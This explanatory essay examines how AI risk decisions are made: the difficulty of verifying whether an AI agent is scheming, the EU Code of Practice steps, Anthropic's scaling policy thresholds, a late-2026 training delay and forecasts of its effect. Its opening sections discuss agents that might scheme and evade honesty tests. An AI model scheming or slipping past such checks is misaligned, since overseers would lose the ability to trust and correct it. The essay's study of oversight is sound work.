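Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can cleanly separate checkable work from the rest. An agent that tests another agent has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret them, so even routine experiments involve judgment. Success on checkable problems is reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way on the other problems, and nobody can measure directly whether it does. Researchers can break a hard question into easier ones, an approach they call scalable oversight, but some of the easier questions will still need judgment. Existing methods also can't reliably combine the answers when their errors are related.

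Some experiments could narrow this dispute. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and asking non-experts to supervise work that experts can check. Carlsmith wants automated researchers to do much of this kind of testing. The reply seems stronger against errors in individual results than against a false assumption that many results share. In the example of the ten tests, thousands of automated experiments would help only if some of them tested the theory itself.

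### What better checking leaves open

Nearly all of these difficulties arise because the answers are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "fuzzy" when they lack clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree on them. But whether an agent is scheming is a matter of fact, and experts' disagreement about it would be settled if they could be shown the answer.

Facts cannot settle one step in the plan the paper describes, where researchers deploy the next agent if the safety assessment is "good enough". Even with a perfectly accurate estimate of a 1% chance of scheming, people would still disagree about whether 1% is good enough and whether one company may accept that risk for everyone else.

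| Question | Would agreement on the facts settle it? |
|---|---|
| Do today's honesty tests work on more capable agents? | Yes |
| Do ten studies share a mistaken assumption? | Yes |
| How much allowance should the estimate make for unknown errors? | Partly |
| Is a 1% chance of scheming low enough? | No |
| Whose agreement does the developer need? | No |

As in the release example, better checking could still make the disagreement matter less, because many people who argue about whether a 1% risk is acceptable would probably accept a risk of one in a billion.

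### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The European Union has rules for this decision in its code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms specific to such models. A developer that signs up agrees to follow these steps:

1. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
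2. It defines risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also justify how it will use the tiers to keep the risk acceptable.
3. It compares the model with these criteria and adds a safety margin.
4. It proceeds only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.
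5. It sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, which must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding.

The steps let the developer choose the acceptable level of risk. The safety margin has to allow for tests that miss a capability, safeguards that people get around, and models that improve after the assessment. Each of these can make the estimate wrong, so the margin mainly protects against poor checking. The developer can use surveys and community consultations to gather information about a risk, but it doesn't need the consent of the people it consults. It only has to describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision.

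Developers may instead comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The developer makes the initial decision, but the Commission's enforcement powers, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026, include recalling a model.

Some thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for decisions about AI risk, depend on words that people could interpret differently. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, the policy recommends that its developer give a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Two people could agree on how much the risk would increase but disagree about whether that increase is significant.

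The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a measure of AI development that normally grows 9-fold each year would have to grow about 81-fold.

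Even this threshold requires judgment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, because the safety documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress.

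Anthropic has also changed its commitments on these risks. It would pause development under the policy's first version if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a factual claim about competitors and may be right, but any company in a race can use it to justify continuing.

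| | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the threshold** | The developer | Anthropic |
| **Who decides whether to proceed** | The developer | Anthropic |
| **Who reviews the reasoning** | The AI Office | Outside reviewers, for some risk reports |
| **Who bears the risk** | The public, as well as the developer | The public, as well as Anthropic |

Anthropic's risk reports are meant to explain whether the company believes the risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". The company is thus accepting risks for people who have no vote. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of the reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties eventually judge whether each developer's safety arguments are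 adequate.

### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic was willing to extend it. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of later ones.

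The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the company's other research would continue. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

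Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both sets of forecasts could therefore share the model's errors.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead and still hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate also does not measure whether the delay achieved its main purpose. If better security stopped someone from stealing the model, the six weeks would have been valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they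 would have without the delay.

Several of the remaining disagreements are factual. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. An independent evaluator inside the company might be able to find out. People also disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the optimistic view without arguing for it.

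Another factual question is whether it would help for Anthropic to stop alone. A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. This argument against stopping fails if a rival would do just as well as Anthropic.

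Even if everyone agreed on all of this, they could still disagree about how much risk the benefits of AI justify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient with two years to live may want to take a risk that a healthy parent of young children would refuse, even if they agree on when a cure will come and how likely a catastrophe is.

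In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic proposes slowing from 90 km/h to about 85 when it should stop the car. Part of the disagreement between Häggström and Anthropic is about how near the edge is. But someone who agreed with Häggström about that might still keep driving to get a dying passenger to a hospital.

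The critics are closer to Amodei on who should have the final say. He wants the government to be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk, without "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports that power but thinks the current state of risk assessment makes contested judgment calls unavoidable. Lifland still thinks it would be better for a government to make them than for companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that the concerns did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

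### What an AI adviser could contribute

An AI system could help with such a decision without making it. It could estimate the risks, give a range for each estimate and identify the assumptions that several estimates share. It could also work out which differences in values would change the answer.

Suppose everyone agrees that slowing AI development by a year would delay its benefits by a year and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Slowing is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as losing a year of benefits. One person, who counts only people alive today, thinks it would be 40 times as bad, while another, who also counts future generations, thinks it would be 5,000 times as bad.

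| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Break-even weight | Person with a weight of 40 | Person with a weight of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | Carry on | Slow down |
| 1 percentage point | 100 | Carry on | Slow down |
| 5 percentage points | 20 | Slow down | Slow down |

These two people disagree whenever the reduction is between 0.02 and 2.5 percentage points. An adviser could therefore tell them that a study of whether the reduction is 0.5 or 1 point would change neither person's decision. Evidence that it was 3 points would lead them to the same decision.

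The adviser could also keep a record of dissent that separates forecasts from values, because later events may help test Lifland's estimate of two to three days but not the weight of 40. Developers that follow the EU Code already have to explain how they decided to proceed. They could attach the objections to that explanation, with the evidence that would change each objector's mind.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it may share weaknesses with the models under assessment. A model from another company would help, though models from different companies learn from similar data. In either case, people would still have to judge the reviewing model's estimates, which is the difficulty Bowkis and colleagues describe.

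Like any forecaster, the adviser could also influence the decision by leaving out an outcome, such as lost jobs. Parties who cannot agree on which outcomes to list could ask for a separate table for each list.

Leaving the final choice to people would take little time as long as companies make such decisions only a few times a year. If AI research speeds up, the decisions may come so often that people start approving whatever the adviser suggests. A waiting period before each new model joins the research would give them some time to think, even if it barely delayed superintelligence.
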